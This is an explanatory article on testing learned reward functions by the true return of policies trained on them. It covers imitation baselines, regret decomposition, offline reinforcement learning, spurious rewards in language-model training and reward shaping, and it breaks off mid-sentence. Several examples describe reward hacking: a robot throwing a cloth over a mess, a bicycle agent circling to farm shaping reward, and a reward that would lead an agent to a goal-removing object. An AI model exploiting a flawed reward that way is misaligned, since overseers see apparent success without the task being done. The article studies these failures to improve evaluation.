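# Judging learned reward functions by the policies they train, with imitation learning as the baseline

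## How is a learned reward function tested by training a policy on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more frequent. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a good formula for rewarding an agent that cleans a table. For tasks like this, researchers try to learn the formula, called the reward function, from people's judgements about which behaviour is better or from recordings of people doing the task. The learned function is often a neural network, and researchers can't tell from its weights whether it rewards the right things. They usually test it by training an agent on the learned reward and seeing how well the agent does the task.

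That check is cleanest on a task where the experimenters know the right reward and hide it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with seven Atari games. The researchers covered the score display with a black rectangle, and in the racing game Enduro they also covered the speedometer. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and clicked on the better one, which in Enduro meant the one with more overtaking. The agent learned what to aim for from these clicks alone, and the researchers used the game's real score to grade the result. They also tested eight simulated robot tasks. A walking robot's run normally ends when it falls over, which would reveal that falling is bad, so they let the runs continue and made the hidden reward penalize falls.

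The vocabulary for such tasks comes from a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the cars on the road. An action $a$ is a move the agent can make, such as steering left. A transition is one step from state $s$, through action $a$, to the next state $s'$; the environment's dynamics fix how probable each next state is. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives every transition a number. One run of the policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

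$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari, so a point 100 steps away is worth $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ of a point now. The expected return $G_R(\pi)$ is the average return over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. Below, $R$ is the hidden true reward that defines success, and $\hat R$ is the learned reward.

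### Learning a reward from choices and from examples

To turn clicks into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. It works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Add up the learned reward over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(1)}}{e^{\hat R(1)}+e^{\hat R(2)}}$$

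where $\hat R(1)$ and $\hat R(2)$ are the two sums. If they are 3 and 2, the probability is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)\approx 0.73$. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. A click on clip 1 costs $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ in the training loss, and a click on clip 2 costs about 1.31, so the surprising answer pulls harder on the network. People also misclick, at a rate that does not fall to zero however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71.

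The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length, so the clicks cannot determine which reward counts as zero, and the researchers had to normalise the network's output before training on it. The size of a difference in reward is also hard to learn. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The model can learn that the second gap is bigger only if the comparisons happen to include clips with rewards in between.

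A contractor needed three to five seconds per answer, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Many experiments instead use a program that looks up the hidden score and picks whichever clip earned more. These synthetic labels are quick to produce, and they remove one source of doubt because they are guaranteed to agree with the true reward.

The other source of data is demonstrations, and inferring a reward function from them is inverse reinforcement learning. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a probability model in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

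$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\hat R(\tau')}$$

$\hat R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of the trajectory, and $Z$ sums over every possible trajectory so that the probabilities add up to one. If one trajectory's reward is 2 higher than another's, it is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely. The model can accommodate mediocre demonstrations because it treats them as less probable, not impossible. Its name refers to the principle of choosing, among all distributions that match the demonstrations on the chosen features, the one that makes no further assumptions.

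Ziebart and colleagues applied this to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns, and estimated the weight of each count in the drivers' reward. For example, fitting raises the weight on interstate miles if the drivers cover more of them than the current model predicts, and lowers it if they cover fewer. At the optimum, the predicted and observed counts agree. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from the same formula. Bradley-Terry is in effect this rule with only two options, since the person picks between two clips, while the demonstrator picks among all possible trajectories.

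$Z$ is hard to compute when there are many possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues could compute what they needed step by step on a road map, but nobody can list the trajectories of a robot with continuous joint angles. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a method that trains a policy together with the reward and estimates the sum from a sample of that policy's trajectories. Such a method produces both a reward and a policy, which matters when deciding which policy to score.

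### Policies straight from the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be used to train a policy without keeping a reward function. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy by supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the label. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the canonical approach to imitation. The imitation baseline of Ibarz and colleagues belongs to this family. It trains the agent to value the demonstrator's action above all others by a fixed margin. For Enduro, it learned from five recorded games, which contained about 42,000 transitions.

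Adversarial imitation needs the environment as well as the recordings. The policy plays for a while, and a classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's output then serves as the policy's reward, which is higher the more a move looks like the demonstrator's. The policy improves, the discriminator trains again, and the process repeats. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is designed to produce only a policy. Fu and colleagues built a variant, AIRL, whose discriminator is structured so that they can extract a reward function from it afterwards.

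Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learns "how" the expert solves the task, while inverse reinforcement learning learns "why" the expert behaves that way. Learning the "why" takes more work, usually a second round of training and a good deal of tuning. Imitation is therefore the natural baseline. If cloning the same demonstrations gives an equally good policy, the learned reward has added nothing on that task, and any advantage has to show up somewhere else.

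Comparing a policy trained on a learned reward with an imitation baseline is less fair when the two methods get different data. In the main comparison by Ibarz and colleagues, the reward-learning agent had the demonstrations plus up to 6,800 preference labels, while the imitation baseline had only the demonstrations. A better score for the reward-learning agent therefore reflects the extra labels and the reinforcement learning as much as the reward model.

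### The test, step by step

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call the procedure the "rollout method" and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the method as the typical way to evaluate a reward model.

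Experimenters must decide whether to freeze a learned reward or keep updating it while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues kept updating theirs. Ibarz and colleagues did so in 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps under a fixed reward model, the annotator compared clips of that play, and the reward model trained again on the enlarged set of labels. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise lets the reward adapt as the robot's policy changes. The alternative is to stop learning the reward at some point and train against the resulting function, as *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) does for one of its baselines. Testing a single reward function requires freezing it. A policy trained under a changing reward is the product of a whole sequence of functions,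 with people correcting mistakes along the way, so its score doesn't measure how good the last one is.

An optimiser, meaning a reinforcement learning or planning algorithm, then uses the learned reward to produce a policy, called the induced policy. Ideally, the test would use the best policy for the learned reward, or all of them if several tie. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines this ideal score as the average true return over every policy that is optimal under the learned reward, but does not use it because finding an optimal policy in its environments is intractable. A real test uses whatever policy the optimiser reaches within its budget, so the score depends on both the reward and the optimiser.

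Then the experimenters run the policy and add up the true reward. The total can vary with the random seed, because the same reward and algorithm produce different policies from different seeds. With synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs per robot task and three per game, but they had only one run per task with real human feedback. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a study of rewards for robot policies, uses three training seeds and 2,000 test episodes for each. The total can also depend on whether the agent is exploring, because an agent in training sometimes tries random actions, which lower its return. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) separates the return an agent collects while it learns from its return in special evaluation runs, usually without exploration, and notes that the second tends to be higher.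 Results are therefore not comparable when one paper reports training return and another reports evaluation return.

Where no true reward exists, people have to judge the behaviour by watching it. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and they could only present the result as a description and a video.

The last step is to compare the policy's score with others, because a score means little on its own. In Enduro, the learned-reward agent of Ibarz and colleagues averaged 1,200 points. The same algorithm trained on the true score reached 1,930, and the human demonstrator averaged 641. A full comparison includes a policy trained on the true reward, the imitation baselines, a random policy, and the demonstrator if there is one.

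Two summary numbers are common. Regret is the true return lost by following the induced policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret}=G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

Nobody knows the best policy $\pi^*_R$ in a complicated task, so a policy trained on the true reward usually stands in for it. Measured this way, regret can come out negative, since a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one. The normalised score places the policy on a scale from random behaviour (0) to the reference policy (1):

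$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{G_R(\pi_{\hat R})-G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{G_R(\pi_{\text{reference}})-G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

For example, Fu and colleagues tested AIRL and GAIL, the imitation baseline, on Ant, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot should run forwards. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations by an expert policy trained on the true reward. The expert's mean return was 1537.9 and the random policy's was −108.1. AIRL reached 1238.6, so its regret is 1537.9 − 1238.6 = 299.3 and its normalised score is (1238.6 + 108.1) / (1537.9 + 108.1) = 0.82. GAIL reached 1358.7, which gives a regret of 179.2 and a normalised score of 0.89. Learning a reward function therefore produced no better policy than imitation on this task, though Fu and colleagues call the difference between the two methods negligible across their benchmarks.

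Subtracting the random policy's return matters because a plain ratio of returns can mislead. On their Pendulum task, all returns are negative: −179.6 for the expert, −204.7 for AIRL and −654.5 for random actions. Dividing AIRL's return by the expert's gives 1.14, which wrongly suggests that AIRL beat the expert by 14 percent. Subtracting the random return from both before dividing gives a normalised score of 0.95. The plain ratio is safe only when random behaviour earns a return of about zero, as in the maze experiment of *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023). There, new agents trained on an extracted reward got 73.72 percent of the return of agents trained on the true reward.

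The top of the scale also has to be chosen carefully. Ibarz and colleagues set 1 to the best return any of their own setups achieved in a game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, none of those setups learned to resurface for air. The agent with the full set of labels scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. A setup can therefore score 1 on their scale in Seaquest but close to 0 on a scale where 1 is the return of the agent trained on the true score.

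### Which policy gets the score

A paper that claims to evaluate a learned reward may report the score of any of three policies: the one trained alongside the reward, a new one trained from scratch on the frozen reward, or a new one trained on the frozen reward in a changed environment. AIRL's 0.82 on Ant is a score for the first kind, in which the policy and the reward adjust to each other during training.

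McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the policy trained alongside the reward the "sampler", since its behaviour supplies the clips that people compare. In adversarial methods, the sampler is the generator policy. A good score for the sampler shows that the reward and policy together can solve the task. This is enough for someone who only wants a working policy in that one environment, and the reward can then be discarded. But McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method should not be called reward learning. They see it as a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward only an aid to training.

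Retraining from scratch is a stricter test. The new policy, which McKinney and colleagues call the "relearner", starts with random behaviour, so it passes through states that the sampler stopped visiting long ago or never visited. The frozen reward has to give sensible guidance in those states too. In a simulated running task, the researchers learned ten rewards for each experimental setting and trained five new policies on each reward, so that no reward would be judged bad because of one unlucky training run.

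Gleave and colleagues scored all three kinds of policy in one small task, PointMaze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. In the changed version, the wall is in a different place, and a policy from the original maze runs straight into it. The figures are mean true returns (over nine seeds for the retrained policies), and values nearer zero are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, changed maze |
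|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The generator policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards perform very well, and the one trained with the state-and-action version slightly outperforms a policy trained on the true reward. But when a new policy is trained on that state-and-action reward in the same maze, it gets the worst result in the table. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator policy makes but fail on those made by a policy that has just started training. Policies trained on the reward learned from preferences perform well in both mazes.

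Retraining a policy in a changed environment most directly tests whether a learned reward function states the goal separately from the way of reaching it, which was the original reason for wanting one. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze, and they also shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs so that the old gait no longer worked. A cloned policy, the baseline, comes with no reward to retrain on, so without new demonstrations the experimenters can only run it unchanged in the new environment and measure how well it does.

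## When does the policy's score misjudge the reward?

A policy can do badly in a rollout test because the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because the optimiser failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. Splitting the regret into two terms keeps these causes apart. Let $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ be a policy that maximises the learned reward perfectly, and $\pi_{\hat R}$ the policy that the optimiser actually produced. Then

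$$\underbrace{G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R})}_{\text{regret}}=\underbrace{G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})}_{\text{reward loss}}+\underbrace{G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})-G_R(\pi_{\hat R})}_{\text{optimiser gap}}$$

The reward loss is never negative, because no policy earns more true return than $\pi^*_R$. The optimiser gap can have either sign, because the optimiser maximises $\hat R$ while the gap counts $R$. Suppose a robot told to clean a table has three options, and its learned reward mostly measures how tidy the table looks to a camera:

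| Behaviour | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the table | 100 | 90 |
| Throw a cloth over the mess | 10 | 120 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

A perfect optimiser throws the cloth, so the reward loss is 90. A weaker optimiser may never discover the cloth and may settle on cleaning instead. The gap is then 10 − 100 = −90 and the regret is zero, so the reward gets a perfect score on the test even though its best policy hides the mess. An optimiser that learns nothing leaves the robot standing still, with a gap of 10 and a regret of 100. The same reward can therefore get three different results, depending only on the optimiser.

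The gap can be negative only if the learned reward is flawed. If the best policy for the learned reward is also the best for the true reward, a weak optimiser cannot find a policy with a higher true return.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, write that a good reward may look poor because of unstable algorithms, badly chosen settings or chance. They add that reward hacking can make a flawed reward look strong, but this holds only if the testers score the policy with the flawed reward itself or with a measure that shares its flaw. Scoring the policy with a hidden true reward would show the drop in performance.

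### Sound rewards that fail

Gleave and colleagues use "false negative" for a reward that matches what the user wants but that the optimiser fails to maximise. The clearest case is an agent that does poorly even when trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on the real score in the game Enduro, and it learned poorly because random driving rarely overtakes another car. The score defines success in this test, so its reward loss is zero and the optimiser gap accounts for the whole shortfall. DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, does better when trained on the same score.

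The PointMaze results contain a smaller case. In the changed maze, the reward learned from preferences trained better policies than the true reward did (−5.04 against −6.59). Apart from chance differences between seeds, the optimiser therefore fell at least 1.55 short of the best achievable score when it trained on the true reward. Ranking the two functions by these scores would put the true reward below the learned one.

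Training a reference policy on the true reward with the same algorithm catches some false negatives. If the reference policy fails too, the task is too hard for the algorithm, and the test can't be used to judge the learned reward. The reference doesn't help when the algorithm can optimise one reward but not the other. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, training on learned rewards tended to be less stable than training on the true reward, although average performance was comparable, so a single bad run on a learned reward is weak evidence against it.

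### Wrong rewards that pass

The opposite error is a false positive, which Gleave and colleagues illustrate with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, so its regret is zero. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C and gets a true reward of 0, when it could have got 1 at B. The zero regret didn't reveal this error because the policy's behaviour depended only on which state the learned reward ranked first.

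Two of the six possible rankings of three states put A on top, so a reward that ranked them at random would pass this test one time in three. With ten states, 362,880 rankings put the same state on top. A good score shows that the learned reward ranks the right behaviour first among those available in that environment, but it doesn't test the order of the rest.

The same thing happens with small errors in an otherwise sensible reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, considered a robot whose user cares equally about short paths and smooth ones. They compared two slightly wrong estimates of that preference, one with a weight of 0.6 on smoothness and the other with 0.6 on shortness. A planner found the best path under each estimate. With the goal in one place, the smoothness estimate had a regret of 0.08 and the shortness estimate 0.52. Moving the goal changed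 the regrets to 0.17 and zero, which reversed the ranking. They also proved that, in the worst case, a nearly perfect score in one planning problem guarantees nothing about the score in another. In their simulations, scores in training and test problems had an average correlation of 0.80 for a robot serving drinks but only 0.48 for a simulated car, where the correlation was sometimes negative.

Looking inside a learned reward can reveal an error that doesn't show up in the policy's score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world. The agent received 1 for reaching a goal square, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and 0 otherwise. They trained the network on an expert policy's moves, using images of the grid before and after each move together with the true reward.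 The network's predictions closely matched the true reward on such moves.

The correct rule needs both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. Michaud and colleagues measured how much each pixel affected the network's output and found that the first image hardly mattered. They suspected that the network was only checking whether a goal was visible in the second image. The agent hides the goal when it stands on it, so in the training data "no goal visible" and "goal reached" always coincided. They tested this guess with images they made by hand:

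- With the goal deleted from the grid, the network output a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, it output about 0, when the right answer was 1.
- With many goals on the grid, it output a large negative number.

Yet a policy trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the grid with goals in both corners. There, the network wrongly gave about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal, but it gave slightly less than 0 for every other move, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues say the learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removes all goals when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero. They did not build this environment, so the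 failure is a prediction from the rule they found.

They also found that a reward learned for Seaquest depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns points. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network tracked the ball instead. Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the policy trained on it did better relative to one trained on the true reward. It reached 540 points, 58 percent of the 934 reached with the true reward, compared with 41 percent (712 out of 1,746) when the display was visible.

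### When the episode's ending gives the task away

In some tests, the reward makes little difference to the score. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme example, an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the same return there, so every reward function has zero regret. The problem is harder to see in real benchmarks, where a common cause is the rule for ending an episode.

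Take a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls, and pay it the same reward $c$ at every step. If it stays up for $T$ steps, its return is

$$c+\gamma c+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}c=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, falling at step 50 earns 39.5 and staying up for 1,000 steps earns almost 100, so the robot learns to stay upright from a reward with no information about standing or falling. With $c=-1$ it learns to fall as soon as possible. In a task that ends on success, such as reaching a goal, −1 is the helpful constant because the agent learns to finish quickly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) cites an earlier finding by Freire and colleagues that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard benchmarks.

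This is a particular problem for learned rewards. Preference labels on clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so whether the robot stands or falls may depend on how the experimenters normalise the reward. Adversarial imitation has a similar problem with the sign of the discriminator's reward.

Christiano and colleagues removed these clues from their tests. They let the robots' runs continue after a fall, and they stopped telling the Atari agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent's episode continued. For the synthetic labels, they added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from comparisons.

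### Wrong rewards on recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it act in the environment. It suits reward learning because experimenters can relabel old recordings with a new reward and train on them. However, the resulting policy can score well in rollouts even when the reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. On many datasets, the wrong rewards produced good policies, and in a few cases these beat the policies trained on the true reward.

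Their explanation combines a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they assign low value to actions that lead to situations missing from the recordings, since nobody knows what happens there. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi\; G_{\hat R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded data}$$

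If every policy that stays within the data is good, the choice of reward $\hat R$ has little effect on how well the trained policy performs. This is nearly the case for recordings of the one-legged Hopper robot. Each recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy can stay in familiar situations for long only by continuing to hop. Li and colleagues removed the final, failing transitions before training on wrong rewards, but training still discouraged falling because the data contained nothing after a fall. With expert recordings, the reward also matters little, because only the expert's own behaviour stays within the data.

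The effect weakened where the theory predicts it should. When the recordings came from many different policies, there were several ways to stay within the data, some good and some bad, and policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one. In HalfCheetah, a running task where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behaviour cloning.

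Shin and colleagues found the same weakness when they looked for datasets on which to test rewards learned from preferences. It is easy to explain for advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher return than expected. If all rewards are zero, no action leads to higher return than expected, so all weights are equal and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning.

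The results from Shin and colleagues show how much the control matters. The table gives scores in percent, normalised against a policy trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues report the scores for learned rewards on this scale, and the other two columns are calculated from the returns they report. The constant is the average true reward in the dataset.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
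|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 93.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Medium maze | 86.4 | −16 | −11 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 93.6 | 104 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | 103.0 | 97 | 95 |

The learned rewards for the small maze and for Hopper have nearly the same score. In the maze, that score is good evidence that the learned reward contains something useful, because a constant reward scores only 13. On Hopper, a constant reward does better than the learned one, so the learned reward's score of 93.6 is not evidence of reward learning. Shin and colleagues focused their main comparison on datasets where trivial rewards reduced performance by at least about a fifth, which kept both mazes and excluded every Hopper dataset.

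### Random rewards in language models

Language models can improve under rewards that are pure noise. Developers often train them on mathematics problems with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution and pays 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this check with worse ones while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The gains after 300 training steps were:

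| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 at random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting the answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Spurious rewards brought little improvement or made results worse on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that train with very little supervision, and both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit the reward with gains that came from the model.

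Surprisingly, random rewards can train a model. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average reward more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't because of clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each word or word fragment. By their derivation, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. Making the model start each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without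 any training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions instead. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 arose because the test's prompt format made the untrained model look worse than it was.

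Leaked questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains in uncontaminated settings. They attribute these gains to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two snapshots of one OLMo model, taken shortly before and shortly after it began a training phase with more high-quality and task-focused data. Both snapshots trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each, and the test problems were newly generated. With answers written by the earlier snapshot, the later one rose from 13.5 percent to as much as 80 percent, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5 percent. Since the answers and rewards were the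 same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

The 80 percent comes from the best run, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. On average, the later snapshot gained only 4.5 points in that setting, and 13.7 points when it learned from its own answers. Mao and colleagues' results therefore conflict less with Wu and colleagues' than they first appear to, because random rewards sometimes improve a model a lot but don't do so reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

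### Controls

A rollout test needs to show that a worse reward would have produced a worse score. The easiest way to check this is to train other policies on rewards known to be useless and compare their scores with the score of the policy trained on the learned reward.

Training a policy on a constant reward shows whether it can learn about the task just from when episodes end. Both +1 and −1 need testing, because +1 helps when episodes end on failure and −1 helps when they end on success. With GRPO, a constant reward produces no learning, so the control has to be a random reward. Random rewards drawn between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step, so they favor long episodes, as a positive constant does. Drawing them symmetrically around zero removes this bias. Results also vary a great deal between runs, so a fair comparison averages over many seeds.

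Flipping the sign of the reward is the harshest control. If a policy does equally well on $\hat R$ and on $-\hat R$, the score cannot be evidence that the reward points in the right direction. Li and colleagues propose training on zero, random and negated rewards and turning the worst of the three true returns into a measure of how much the data alone give away:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

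Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. If it is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the bias is 100/20 = 5. If even the worst policy matches the best return, the bias is infinite, as Li and colleagues found for expert recordings of Hopper and a two-legged walker. A rollout score on such data cannot test the reward.

Fixed-length episodes remove the clue from episode endings when the agent trains in a simulator. They help less with recorded data. If the recordings stopped at each failure, the data after that point is still missing even when the end markers are hidden, so the experimenters need recordings that continue after failures.

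A second optimiser addresses the optimiser gap, and is most useful when the experimenters report each policy's learned return along with its true return. In the table-cleaning example, the weak optimiser's policy gets a learned return of 90 and a true return of 100, while a stronger optimiser's policy gets 120 and 10. A higher learned return with a lower true return proves that the reward is flawed, whichever optimiser is better in general. If the second optimiser instead raises both returns, the first score was at least partly a false negative. In very small environments, an exact planner can remove the gap. The controls also need a second optimiser. On the two-legged walker, one of Li and colleagues' five algorithms failed almost completely with wrong rewards, while others still did well on some of the same data.

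None of these controls would detect the error in the reward that ranks A over C over B. A policy trained on it outperforms policies trained on constant or random rewards, a policy trained on its negation fails, and a perfect optimiser still goes to A. Detecting the error requires testing in an environment where A is out of reach or examining the reward directly, either with hand-made inputs like those of Michaud and colleagues or by measuring its distance from a known true reward.

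## When does a learned reward train a better policy than the true reward?

In some experiments, an agent trained on a learned reward does better at the real task than an agent trained on the true reward. This looks impossible, since the true reward defines success and no policy can earn more of it than the best one. But training rarely finds the best policy. Let $\pi_R$ be the policy that the optimiser actually produces from the true reward. The learned reward's advantage is then

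$$G_R(\pi_{\hat R})-G_R(\pi_R)=\underbrace{\big[G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi_R)\big]}_{\text{shortfall with the true reward}}-\underbrace{\big[G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R})\big]}_{\text{regret of the learned reward}}$$

The advantage of a learned reward is the shortfall from the best possible return when training on the true reward, minus the shortfall when training on the learned reward. Neither shortfall can be negative. If the best possible return is 100, training on the true reward reaches 70 and training on the learned reward reaches 85, the advantage is 30 − 15 = 15. No learned reward could have an advantage of more than 30 in this case. With a perfect optimiser, training on the true reward has no shortfall, so training on a learned reward can at best match it.

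A learned reward can therefore train a better policy than the true reward only when the optimiser is limited, for example by a short training budget or exploration that never reaches the reward. The better policy doesn't show that the learned reward describes the task correctly. The learned reward may have the same best policies as the true one and be easier to learn from. Or its best policy may be a bad one that the optimiser never reached, as with the robot that cleaned the table because it hadn't discovered the cloth.

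### Extra reward that leaves the task unchanged

Designers often add reward for progress, which is called shaping, but the agent can learn to collect this reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle with four positions on the way to a goal. Each move earns −1, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forwards and back earns 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in a more realistic bicycle simulator. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

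The slides present a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who found a safe way to add such rewards. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each transition:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a move forwards still gives a reward of 2, but a move back now gives −4. Going forwards and back gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

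With discounting, the added rewards cancel in the same way. Over three steps they sum to

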